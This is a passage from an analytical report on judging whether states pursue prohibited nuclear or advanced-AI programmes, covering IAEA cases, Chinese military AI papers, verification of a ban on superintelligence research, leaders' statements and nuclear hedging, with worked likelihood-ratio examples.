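In the third example, the IAEA had strong indications that a foreign specialist helped Iran develop a system for setting off explosives evenly over a surface, and the instruments for monitoring the tests. A member state told the agency that he had spent much of his career on this technology in his own country's nuclear weapons programme. He was in Iran from about 1996 to 2002, ostensibly to help make nanodiamonds, and the IAEA confirmed his stay in three ways, including by interviewing him. One of his publications also helped the agency confirm when Iran had built a large explosives chamber and what its dimensions were.

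His declared purpose was plausible. Nanodiamonds form when explosives detonate in a closed vessel, so making them takes much the same skills and similar equipment as weapons work. A former weapons scientist looking for civilian work might well choose that business. His background was a good reason to investigate, but the analysts also needed the chamber and the reported experiments to make a case.

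Selecting only suspicious papers can make the evidence look stronger than it is. The Institute for Science and International Security (2024) surveyed several hundred recent Iranian papers and chose 157 for close study because they discussed technology relevant to building a weapon. It considers this literature an important indicator of Iran's priorities. As with the PLA contract notices, calculating a likelihood ratio would require a comparison group, here papers from countries of similar size with no weapons programme. Analysts would also have to consider whether any of the papers were fake. *Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation*, a paper for an IAEA symposium, describes the risk that false information, including in the scientific literature, could mislead analysts.

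### Military papers about commercial models

Analysts have started to read Chinese AI research in the same way. The best-known case involves Llama, a family of language models from the American company Meta that anyone can download. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) reported on a June 2024 paper by six researchers at three institutions, two of which belong to the PLA's Academy of Military Science. The researchers had built a model called ChatBIT by fine-tuning an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 records of military dialogue. ChatBIT was meant to gather and process intelligence and answer questions for operational planning, and the researchers hoped to use it later for training and command decisions.

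The computing involved was probably tiny. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so if each record were 500 tokens long and the team made three passes through the data, the total would be about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One H100 would need a little over three hours, at the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume. The total is less than 1/80,000 of their proposed ceiling, so no one counting chips or measuring electricity would have noticed the work. It could be recognised as military from its data and the authors' employers.

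Identifying the work as military did not show that it was important. The researchers claimed that ChatBIT outperformed some models about 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured this. Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do, and the paper did not say whether the model had been put into service. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" and questioned what the team had achieved. Academics at military institutes also have to publish, and adapting a popular model to a military subject is a fairly easy way to do so.

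Meta said that any use by the PLA was unauthorised because its terms prohibited military uses. It also called one outdated open model irrelevant to a competition in which China was spending more than a trillion dollars, according to Pomfret and Pang. But Meta had few ways to enforce its terms once the files were public. A few days later it allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama. The paper was good evidence that its authors had broken Meta's rules, but whether those rules prohibited military use depended on which country's military was using the model.

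Newer papers describe work that relies even less on other people's equipment. Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, many of them collected by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. The work they describe used distillation, training a smaller model on the answers of a stronger one. In a 2025 paper, researchers from PLA Unit 96941, which works on military intelligence and cyber warfare, described asking OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code. They then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could run entirely on military networks.

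Another group, at the North University of China, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples. The university has close links to the weapons industry, but the model trained on those examples was for monitoring and moderating social media. An analyst who counted papers by affiliation would treat both groups alike. The intended use of the data is a much better indicator of a project's purpose, although the second project might still concern someone worried about censorship.

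Published papers are a poor guide to what an army has. TechCentral's *How Beijing's army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025) reports that Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and purchasing records on Chinese military use of AI, including models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One record was a November 2024 tender for robot dogs that would scout together and clear explosives. NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms* reports that Reuters could not find out whether anyone had supplied them.

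Armies also choose what to publish. The lead researcher on the Libya simulation wrote that his team had disclosed only a small part of its work. Colville, in *The Central Military Commission on AI in the Army*, suggests that a journal article by Chinese military staff could be signalling or misdirection, though its content matched newspaper findings that drew on other sources. An analyst should therefore give more weight to a routine technical paper written with no expectation of foreign readers than to a sweeping survey of future warfare.

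### Weapons experts who work on safety

A company that hires a virologist, a nuclear weapons designer or a team of hackers may be trying to stop its model from helping people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, found that the companies with the most advanced models routinely take measures against misuse. These measures require a company to test what information about weapons its model can provide, and it usually needs an expert to judge the answers.

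Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, began testing Claude for nuclear risks in 2024. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that they had built a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones, and that was right 96% of the time in preliminary tests. The NNSA had supplied a list of signs that separate questions about building a weapon from questions about energy, medicine or policy. A foreign analyst who knew only that nuclear weapons officials were working with a leading AI developer could easily have concluded that they were designing weapons together.

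Even the fine-tuning data may not reveal a developer's intent. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained a copy to be as capable as possible at biological and cyber tasks, to see how far a malicious user could push those abilities. An inspector who found that copy and its training data, but not the safety report, would have had good reason to be alarmed.

How suspicious it is to hire pathogen specialists depends on the kind of company. Suppose that 90% of prohibited biological programmes employ them, as do 75% of the largest AI developers and 5% of small software firms. For one of the largest developers, the likelihood ratio is 1.2, so a 5% suspicion rises only to about 6%. For a small firm, the ratio is 18, and the same suspicion rises to 49%. These figures are invented, but smaller companies told Boulanin and colleagues that dual-use concerns were rarely a priority,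 so safety work is a less likely explanation at such firms. A small firm that designs drugs would be an exception.

Analysts can look at what the experts produce. Safety testers typically write questions, grade answers and report to a team that can delay a release, and large developers publish some of the results. A company that wants a model to be good at weapons work would need experts to supply worked examples and correct the model's mistakes, and would have no reason to add a filter that stops the finished model from answering. The same people could do both jobs, so an inspector would want to know where the trained copies of the model went and whether anyone outside the testing team could use them.

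### When the banned activity is AI research

Specialised data would be much less useful as evidence of prohibited intent under a ban on research towards superintelligence. Weapons work needs data about weapons, whereas a better way of training language models can be tested on ordinary text. Researchers are the rare input for this kind of work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could verify such a ban but takes no position on exactly which research it should cover. Scher is the lead author of the draft agreement that would impose it.

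Such research needs few chips. Scher relies on Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), which lists 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the computing used to develop each from the paper that introduced it. About half could have been developed with no more than eight H100s, which would cost around $250,000. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, came out of experiments on a single machine with eight older chips, whose combined speed was less than a tenth of one H100's. Scher considers clusters of this size effectively undetectable.

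Barnett's figures are probably too low for a whole research programme. They leave out failed experiments, earlier work and most of the later checks that an idea still works in a large model, and they don't cover the private methods of companies such as OpenAI. The hardware used for new innovations was more than doubling each year. If that continued, the median would reach about 1,000 H100s in 2028, and Scher and colleagues are unsure whether intelligence services could find a cluster of that size. A ban might reverse the trend, though, because researchers with few chips would look for ideas that need less hardware.

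Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually want a big cluster. Scher suggests that inspectors could catch such teams by reviewing the code for every permitted training run on monitored chips and looking for methods that nobody knew before the ban. An unfamiliar method would be a sign of hidden research. But companies already keep many methods secret, so an unfamiliar one might predate the ban. Inspectors would need a confidential record of what each company knew when the ban began, and companies would be reluctant to provide it.

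The other option is to watch the researchers. Scher estimates that there are anywhere from thousands, counting only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer, and thinks tens of thousands is reasonable. Intelligence services could look for unusual hiring and chip rentals in financial records, and interview researchers and people close to them. They could also read the open literature, as the IAEA does, since some researchers might publicly defy a ban for ideological reasons.

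Monitoring even tens of thousands of people would produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 out of 30,000 researchers join a secret project, and 80 of them stop publishing and leave their known employers. A ban would also end many legitimate careers, so perhaps 10% of the other researchers would do the same. Analysts would then have 3,070 people to investigate, of whom only 80, or fewer than 3%, had joined the project. Groups would be easier to spot than individuals. If 20 former colleagues moved to the same small town within six months, retirement would not be a convincing explanation.

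Any expert hired for a covert project could later report it. Scher ranks whistleblowers among the most useful sources on such projects and suggests rewarding them, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The SEC pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also guesses that criminalising the research would cut the effort devoted to it to 1–10% of its previous level, because most people and companies obey the law, but he calls that figure speculative.

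These methods all depend on people doing the research. AI companies are trying to automate it, and Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share, perhaps all, by the time an agreement takes effect. A secret project could then copy a capable model instead of recruiting 100 experts, so there would be no job adverts, missing authors or disgruntled employees. Small models that run on consumer hardware would be especially hard to find.

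Automation would help inspectors in one respect, because governments could record and search everything an AI system does on monitored chips with far fewer legal and moral objections than if they did this to a person. This would work only for chips they knew about, and an AI researcher needs relatively few chips to run.

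## Military doctrine and leaders' statements

Governments publish much of what they want from AI in strategies, speeches and military textbooks. This evidence is easy to collect because anyone with a translator can read it. However, governments can fake it with little effort, and they write some of it for foreign readers.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Governments that enrich uranium generally call their programmes peaceful. Scholars of international relations call a statement like this cheap talk. It carries no penalty, so honest and dishonest governments are equally likely to make it, and its likelihood ratio is 1. A costly signal is a statement or action that would carry a heavy penalty for a dishonest government. Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that the penalty that matters is the one a dishonest government would face, and that an honest government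 may lose little.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst thinks a government is 30% likely to have a prohibited programme. The government then makes a promise that 80% of honest governments and 20% of dishonest ones would make. The likelihood ratio is 0.25, and the probability falls to about 10%. If 95% of both kinds would make the promise, the probability stays at 30%.

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguished two ways to make a signal costly. Leaders can tie their hands by committing themselves in public, so that voters or rivals will punish them for backing down. Or they can sink costs by paying in advance, for example by mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. He conceded that the model's logic against bluffing does not always work in practice, and could not say why.

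CSET adds two more kinds and gives examples of all four for AI.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks the promise | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Building large testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Regularly, in the future | Continuing to account for the chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can recover some of the money | Investing in models that are easier to interpret |

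A public commitment constrains a government only if somebody will punish it for changing course. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain from it. They add that advanced AI could make a country so rich and strong that today's penalties would seem trivial, and that the officials who made the promise may leave or change their minds. Yoder similarly worries that a rising power may cooperate because it is still too weak to risk a confrontation, so its current behaviour is a poor guide to what it will do once it is strong.

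### What leaders and intelligence agencies notice

In a 2013 article, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo examined what observers actually paid attention to, rather than what they should pay attention to according to signalling theory. She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on three cases: American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency, American views of it during Ronald Reagan's second term, and British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War.

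She compared three explanations. Observers might judge an adversary's intentions by its military strength, by costly actions such as invasions and treaties, or by whatever each observer was already inclined to find convincing. The third explanation fitted best, and political leaders differed from intelligence agencies in a consistent way.

Leaders relied heavily on their expectations and personal impressions. In September 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, believed that Hitler would keep a promise made to him in person. Some of his ministers thought Hitler's record of broken promises was better evidence. Chamberlain gave up hope of dealing with Hitler in March 1939, when Germany invaded the rest of Czechoslovakia. Yarhi-Milo thinks he was influenced both by the invasion itself, which carried real risks for Germany, and by the personal humiliation. Reagan likewise changed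 his view of Soviet intentions partly because of his meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev. His defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, saw the same Soviet concessions and did not change his mind.

Intelligence agencies mostly counted weapons, which they did well. In April 1938 the British military chiefs estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942 and considered an earlier war unlikely, but war began in September 1939. American estimates of the Soviet Union were sometimes circular, because analysts assumed certain intentions to forecast Soviet forces and then inferred intentions from the forecast.

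Yarhi-Milo did not ask whose judgements were more accurate. All her cases also involve democracies judging dictatorships, because she could not get adequate records from the dictatorships. If the pattern holds for AI, intelligence agencies will probably put most weight on chips, power and budgets, while presidents will put more on what foreign leaders tell them in person. Agencies and presidents in the same government could then reach different conclusions about the same programme.

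### Iran's ruling against nuclear weapons

For more than two decades, Iran's leaders cited a religious ruling, or fatwa, as proof that they did not want nuclear weapons. *With Ali Khamenei gone, who will restrain Iran from pursuing nuclear weapons?* (Shapoo, 2026) reports that the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, declared such weapons forbidden in an oral ruling in October 2003. Iran repeated this to the IAEA in 2005, and Khamenei sent a message on the subject to a disarmament conference in 2010.

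Analysts disagree about what Khamenei forbade. The National's *Did Ali Khamenei's 'nuclear fatwa' die with him?* (2026) notes that no clear text was ever public, although Khamenei's website summarised the ruling as a ban on both building and using the weapons. Shapoo finds that Khamenei sometimes forbade developing, stockpiling and using them, and at other times seemed to forbid only their use. Isfahani's *Iran's ayatollah pushes the nuclear limits* (2026) is the most hostile, arguing that Khamenei banned only use and that Iran "falsely sold" this as a ban on the bomb. Al Jazeera's *الفتوى النووية.. هل يخرج مجتبى من عباءة أبيه الذي حرّم؟*, an opinion article in Arabic, points out that jurists normally issue a fatwa in a treatise or in reply to a written question, whereas this one appeared in speeches and conference messages. It concludes that the ruling was probably both a religious judgement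 and a political position.

The timing does not settle whether Khamenei was sincere. The IAEA found that Iran's coordinated weapons work ended by late 2003, about when he gave the oral ruling. He may have stopped the work on principle, or he may have stopped it because inspectors were increasing their scrutiny and American troops had just invaded Iraq, and then given a religious reason. Some uncoordinated work continued afterwards, so either the ruling was narrower than Iran claimed or some people ignored it.

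Even an insincere ruling could be evidence of intent if it was hard to reverse. Shapoo argues that a public ban by Iran's highest religious authority made a change of policy politically damaging. This is a reasonable argument that a decision to build a weapon was not imminent, because Khamenei would have had to contradict himself in front of his own followers. It is much weaker evidence about enrichment, which the ruling allowed.

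While Khamenei was alive, Iranian officials also hinted that the policy could change. In 2021 the intelligence minister, Mahmoud Alavi, cited the fatwa but compared Iran to a cornered cat, which may behave differently from a free one. In May 2024 Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to Khamenei, said that Iran had not decided to build a bomb but would have to change its military doctrine if its existence were threatened. These hints were weak evidence of Iran's intent, because a government might talk this way either to prepare its public for a bomb or, with no plan to build one, to deter an attack.

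American and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei on 28 February 2026, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him. Commentators disagree on whether his ruling against nuclear weapons survived. Naqvi, in *The atomic fatwa*, explains that in Shia law a fatwa is a jurist's personal opinion and loses its general force when he dies, while a government decree stands until a successor repeals it. Iran had always presented the ban as a fatwa. Naqvi also writes that a supreme leader may in any case suspend religious rules if the state's survival is at risk. According to The National, a ruling can outlive its author, but its authority depends on whether his successors reaffirm it.

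Officials have since said different things. In March, NDTV's *Iran's Stance On Nuclear Weapon Development Is Unchanged Says Foreign Minister* reports, Abbas Araqchi expected no significant change but said he could not yet judge the new leader's views. In July, state television's English-language website still praised the fatwa, in Press TV's *Imam Khamenei's historic fatwa against nuclear weapons through lens of civilization-building jurisprudence* (2026). By 22 November a senior general was saying that Islamic rulings on nuclear weapons could change, according to Goldberg (2026), in *Could Iran legalize nuclear bombs?*

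Isfahani believes that Iran is racing towards a bomb. He points to another limit Iran had set itself, a maximum missile range of 2,000 km. On 20 March it fired two missiles towards the base on Diego Garcia, about 4,000 km away. On 31 October the new leader's website reported that he had ordered his commanders to answer threats "with no geographical limit". The launch and the order are better evidence than the general's remark, because the launch shows what Iran can do and the order binds its commanders. But both concern missiles, not nuclear weapons. The IAEA had seen no attempt to rebuild the bombed nuclear sites, although it could not see everything.

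It is also unclear who is speaking. Isfahani notes that no independently verified photograph, recording or video of Mojtaba Khamenei has appeared since the February strike. A new written ruling from him, or his public refusal to renew the old one, would be more informative than a general's opinion, but only if outsiders could be confident that it came from him.

### Chinese and American plans for military AI

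China and the United States both openly say they want AI for their armed forces. In a 2017 plan, China's State Council called for AI to support military command, simulations and equipment. In its 2019 defence white paper, the government wrote that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Chinese military writers usually call this "intelligentised" warfare, the stage after "informatised" warfare, which relied on networks and precision weapons. They expect AI to help commanders make decisions and to control large numbers of unmanned weapons. Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress in October 2022 that China would speed up the development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities".

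In a January 2026 strategy, Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He set up seven priority projects, including one to develop AI agents that help with tasks from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. He also told officials to write "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. This policy led to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

An analyst in either country could find accurate, alarming quotations in the other's documents, but these would not help identify a prohibited programme, because neither country has agreed to forgo military AI. Published plans for military AI, like companies' military ties, are too common to raise much suspicion.

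"Military AI" is also a broad category. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) include logistics, training and office work alongside command, intelligence and autonomous weapons. They add that governments disagree about what counts as military. Some armies also police borders, fight organised crime or provide disaster relief, so a strategy for "military AI" may cover flood rescue in one country and only combat in another.

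### The American turn to "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official documents. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the change under the heading "Ushering in Super Intelligence". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains that the AI field already uses the term for superhuman AI, the kind that Scher and colleagues want governments to ban. A foreign analyst who saw only the heading could think that the United States had announced a programme to build such AI.

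However, the order reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* defines the new term as whatever American law already calls artificial intelligence. That covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, including a program that forecasts demand for aircraft parts. Hindustan Times attributes the change of term to the technology's unpopularity, and cites a poll in which 73% of respondents opposed a new data centre in their community.

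Counting words would badly mislead analysts. The Commerce Department's November rule on remote access to chips refers throughout to "advanced SI models", with a footnote explaining the abbreviation. A count of the term in American documents would show a sudden surge from the end of September, with no change in what anyone was building. The term's meaning could still change, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition that reflects the technology's growing capabilities.

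### Statements that say more

Some statements do help to separate permitted from prohibited work, most clearly statements of a goal that the rule forbids. Patell and Guest observe that several American developers explicitly aim to build AI that outperforms humans at most or all cognitive tasks. That goal is lawful today, but if a ban on superintelligence came into force, an instruction to staff to keep pursuing it would be close to an admission of prohibited intent.

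A statement is also stronger evidence of intent if money or orders follow it. Analysts learn little from a general's speech praising drone swarms. They learn more if his army then issues a tender for swarm software, awards the contract and assigns a unit to train with it, because each step commits resources and narrows down the purpose. Announcements without matching spending deserve less weight. In January 2025 Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure, but Dodge and Hochberg (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that actual spending lagged well behind.

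A gap between what leaders say at home and what they say to foreigners can be the most telling sign of intent, though outsiders rarely hear both. On 5 November 1937 Hitler told his military chiefs in private that Germany would have to take territory by force. Two weeks later he met the British politician Lord Halifax, who left with the impression that Germany had "no policy of immediate adventure". Britain would have learned far more from a record of the earlier meeting than from Halifax's three hours with Hitler.

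The two statements have to contradict each other, however. In July 2025 China proposed international cooperation on governing AI while its army was buying AI. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat, and because slowing everyone down would help a country that is behind. Wanting to slow others down is a plausible motive, but a country could have it and still keep the agreement. Their evidence that China intends to cheat is its record on trade agreements, which is relevant but indirect. An analyst who interprets both refusals and offers to negotiate as signs of bad intent is no longer using statements as evidence.

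### Translation, commentators and interested speakers

Translation can also mislead analysts. The Chinese word *zhinenghua*, which translators render as "intelligentised", shares its root with the ordinary word for a smartphone. An "intelligentised" warehouse may only have sensors and a stock database. Translation into Chinese can also cause confusion. Chinese has no capital letters, so a translator of "Super Intelligence" would need to add a note to distinguish Trump's label from the technical term.

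Foreign readers often mistake commentators for authorities. In 1999 two Chinese air force colonels published *Unrestricted Warfare*, a book about fighting a stronger enemy by financial, legal and other unconventional means. An American publisher later added the subtitle *China's Master Plan to Destroy America*, and some readers have treated the colonels' ideas as state policy ever since. Patell and Guest cite a similar error in China, where military researchers treated the Go-playing program AlphaGo as a sign of American state power, although DeepMind, a London company, had built it. Analysts should check who wrote a text, whether the author can give orders, and whether official doctrine later adopted the idea. Authorship is also becoming less certain; Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude largely wrote the middle section of their article.

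Speakers also overstate or understate their ambitions for their own reasons, and Yoder's distinction between reassurance and bargaining helps to predict which they will do. A government that wants to avoid opposition plays down its ambitions, while one that wants to win concessions or deter an attack plays them up. The same army might therefore boast about its AI weapons to a neighbour and call them defensive at the UN.

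Companies have a reason to exaggerate too, because bold goals attract money and staff. Safe Superintelligence, an American start-up named after its goal, raised $1 billion in September 2024, three months after its founding, without a product. Investors may have believed that it could build superintelligence, but the name is weak evidence that it could or that it had begun. A claim in a share prospectus deserves more weight, because investors can sue if it is false.

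## Programmes kept deliberately ambiguous: nuclear hedging as a model

Some governments run nuclear programmes that are neither clearly prohibited nor clearly permitted, because they want the option of building a weapon but have not decided whether to do so. In March 1977 a senior Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. Whether that happened, he said, "depends least of all on Yugoslavia". Fuhrmann notes in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* that Yugoslavia already had reactors and a small plant for extracting plutonium. It was not known to be building a bomb at the time, but Kukoč's warning implied that its programme was not purely civil.

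### Latency and hedging

In his 2002 article *Never Say Never Again*, Levite tried to explain why the dozens of nuclear-armed states that forecasters had expected in the 1960s never appeared. He found that many governments had backed away from a bomb or stopped short of one, and he credited this mainly to American policy. Some of them were hedging, which Levite describes as maintaining, or at least appearing to maintain, a realistic option to build nuclear weapons within a few weeks to a few years. A government may hedge on the way to a bomb or while retreating from one.

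Carlson distinguishes hedging from latency, which can be accidental. A country with an enrichment or reprocessing plant is latent even if its leaders never thought of building a bomb. He found ten countries without nuclear weapons that had mastered one or both technologies.

Hedging is deliberate, but outsiders cannot observe the decision to hedge, so Carlson also uses time to distinguish hedging from latency. A latent country is some years away from a weapon, while a hedging country is weeks or at most a few years away because it has also begun some weaponisation work and is acquiring missiles that could carry a warhead. Analysts should therefore look for steps that shorten the time a government would need to build a weapon.

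Hedging is hard to distinguish from a secret bomb programme because both involve the same steps. One difference is that hedgers usually want their rivals to know what they could do, while a government secretly building a bomb needs to hide it. Fuhrmann compares Argentina and Belgium in the early 1980s. He thinks they could have built a bomb about equally fast, but only Argentina was actively working to make bomb material, and only Argentina worried other governments.

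### Japan

Japan is the usual example of a country that could build a bomb and has chosen not to. At the end of 2024 it owned about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, of which about 8.6 tonnes were in Japan and the rest in Britain and France. The IAEA treats 8 kg as enough for one weapon, so the domestic stock would be enough for more than 1,000. The plutonium comes from power reactors and contains much less plutonium-239 than weapons-grade material does, which would make a bomb harder to design but not impossible.

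Japan also enriches uranium at Rokkasho, in the north, and has been building a large reprocessing plant there since 1993. The civil case for the plant has weakened. Carlson thinks reprocessing makes little economic sense without fast reactors, which are designed to use plutonium, and Japan decided in 2016 to close its prototype, Monju.

Some Japanese officials have openly valued the option. A 1969 foreign ministry policy paper recommended keeping the economic and technical potential to make nuclear weapons. In 2011 Shigeru Ishiba, who later became prime minister, said that Japan did not need such weapons but that its reactors would let it make a warhead quickly, which he called a tacit deterrent. Carlson cites similar remarks that Satoshi Morimoto made shortly before he became defence minister in 2012.

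Most analysts still call Japan's programme peaceful, with good reason. Nobody has found current weaponisation work. Japan accepted the IAEA's additional protocol in 1999, and since 2004 the agency has regularly concluded that all of the country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. The Rokkasho plant also has a domestic explanation. The local government agreed to store used reactor fuel on the understanding that the plant would reprocess it, and could demand its removal if Tokyo cancelled the project. Power companies would then run out of places to put the fuel.

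Whether Japan is hedging depends partly on the definition. Fuhrmann defines hedging as developing nuclear technology to shorten the path to a bomb in case the world becomes more dangerous, and lists Japan as a hedger along with Brazil, Germany and Spain. Under Carlson's definition, which also requires some weaponisation work, Japan is only latent. An analyst who reports that a country is hedging should therefore say which definition they are using.

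### The dispute over Iran in 2025

On 25 March 2025, Gabbard (2025) gave senators the collective view of the 18 US intelligence organisations she then led, in *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*. They judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader "has not authorized the nuclear weapons program that he suspended in 2003", according to Iran International's *US sees Iran's advocates of nuclear arms emboldened* (2025). She also said that public talk of a bomb was strengthening the bomb's supporters within Iran's government. Gandhi's *Iran not pursuing nukes, but uranium stockpile at its highest, says Gabbard* reports that Iran's uranium stockpile was its largest ever and unprecedented for a country without nuclear weapons.

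Israel attacked Iran on 13 June. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs, had recently taken new steps to turn it into weapons, and could have a bomb within months. President Trump dismissed Gabbard's assessment. On 20 June she said Iran could produce a weapon within weeks to months if it decided to finish one, and on 22 June the United States joined the bombing.

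The facts behind Netanyahu's claim about new weapons work were disputed, and the public has not seen enough evidence to settle the matter. Much of the rest was agreed. A simple calculation with invented probabilities shows how the stockpile could support both positions.

| | Purely civil | Hedging | Building a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before seeing the stockpile | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Chance that such a programme has a stockpile like this | 1% | 50% | 50% |
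| Probability after seeing the stockpile | 3% | 73% | 24% |

The stockpile nearly rules out a purely civil programme and more than doubles the probability that Iran is building a bomb. Yet hedging is still three times as likely as building, as it was before, because the stockpile is equally likely in either case. The evidence is alarming for anyone asking whether the programme is innocent, but it does little to show whether Iran's leader has ordered a bomb. Answering that question requires evidence from inside the government or of weaponisation work.

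The case for striking a nuclear hedger does not require that it has decided to build a weapon. If a government could finish a weapon faster than outsiders could notice the decision and respond, waiting for proof of intent would mean acting too late. That argument is strongest when the remaining steps are short and easy to hide. It would also justify attacking a hedger that was never going to build a weapon.

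An attack can also affect whether a government decides to build nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann argues that serious military threats strengthen its resolve to get them and weaken public opposition. He adds that bombing cannot destroy what scientists know, so a country that mastered the technology on its own can rebuild its sites within a few years.

Later events in Iran are consistent with that argument but do not prove it. In written testimony in March 2026, Gabbard said that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability since the June 2025 strikes, according to City News Dhaka's *Iran not rebuilding enrichment*. She left this out of her spoken testimony, and Democratic senator Mark Warner accused her of omitting what contradicted the president. TIME (2026) quotes IAEA head Rafael Grossi as saying on 3 March that there was "no evidence of Iran building a nuclear bomb". By July,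 Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) reported an American assessment that the new supreme leader wanted a warhead that would fit on a long-range missile.

If that assessment is right, the war may have led Iran to move from hedging to building a bomb. But Iran also had a new leader, who may have wanted a bomb anyway, and the evidence behind the assessment is not public. CBS News' *U.S. and Israel considering new assault on Iran, sources say* reported that by November Israel wanted another joint operation.

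### What the data on latency show

Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) built a widely used dataset on nuclear latency in *Almost nuclear*. They started with the 69 countries that had built a research reactor and searched for enrichment and reprocessing plants from 1939 to 2012, counting a plant only if two independent sources confirmed it. They found 241 plants in 31 countries, and ten of those countries went on to acquire nuclear weapons.

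In 22 of the 31 countries, at least one plant had a military purpose. Fuhrmann and Tkach class any plant that made material for bombs as military, so those 22 include all ten countries that built the bomb. The ten-in-31 rate is therefore not the chance that a civil programme becomes a weapons programme. None of the nine countries with only civil plants built the bomb, but this is not reassuring, because any country that had would not be counted as purely civil.

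Latency may also be a poor guide to what a government will do next. The political scientists Eleonora Mattiacci and Benjamin Jones found in 2016 that latency makes governments more likely both to start a weapons programme and to abandon one. They argue that a government gives up less by stopping if it can easily start again.

*The Nuclear Fuel Cycle and the Proliferation “Danger Zone”* (2020) objects that a yes-or-no measure of nuclear latency treats a single small laboratory like a national industry. Iraq and Libya both count as latent, and both failed to build a bomb. The article instead scores countries on how developed their whole fuel cycle is. It proposes that the risk of proliferation is highest in the middle, because countries below that level cannot build a weapon and those that have passed through it without building one have already passed up many chances. This fits Japan, but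 the analysis is preliminary. It also assumes that the reasons for past restraint will last, and one of Japan's reasons is its alliance with the United States.

Researchers disagree about whether latency protects a country. Fuhrmann and Tkach compared pairs of countries year by year from 1945 to 2000 and found that a latent country was nearly 40% less likely to be the target of a military dispute, though they called this evidence preliminary. In *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), Mehta and Whitlark used a different design focused on violent disputes and concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They also found that latent countries were more likely to face American sanctions.

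The two studies measure different things, so both results could be true. Latency might discourage border incidents without stopping a determined attacker. Neither study proves cause and effect, since countries that can afford an enrichment plant also differ from others in wealth and alliances. Fuhrmann later criticised both studies, one of them his own, for not identifying the conditions under which latency deters.

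Latency can also give a government bargaining power, but only within limits. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, finds a "sweet spot" between too little latency and too much. A government far from a bomb cannot credibly threaten to build one. If it is very close, its rivals may not believe a promise to stop, so they have little reason to make concessions in return. A government that wants concessions therefore has a reason to pause partway, and an analyst could easily mistake the pause for a technical failure or a change of heart.

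### Whether hedging breaks the treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids members without nuclear weapons to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them. It does not mention hedging, but Carlson argues that hedging breaks the treaty. A Soviet draft of September 1965 would also have banned these members from preparing to manufacture nuclear weapons. Negotiators left that phrase out of the final text, but Carlson thinks "manufacture" should include preparation, because otherwise nobody could object until a weapon was complete. He adds that the treaty protects nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes, and that keeping a bomb within reach is not a peaceful purpose.

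Iran and others reply that the treaty permits whatever it does not prohibit, so any fuel-cycle work is lawful if inspectors can monitor it. The dropped Soviet phrase probably supports this side more than Carlson's, since the negotiators considered the word "prepare" and left it out. The treaty also does not ban producing highly enriched uranium or military uses such as submarine reactors.

Carlson accepts that this reading may have seemed reasonable when governments expected inspections to give them enough warning to act. Modern centrifuges can be too fast for that, and he notes that Iran had broken its inspection agreement. This is a strong argument for changing the rule but a weaker one about what the rule currently means.

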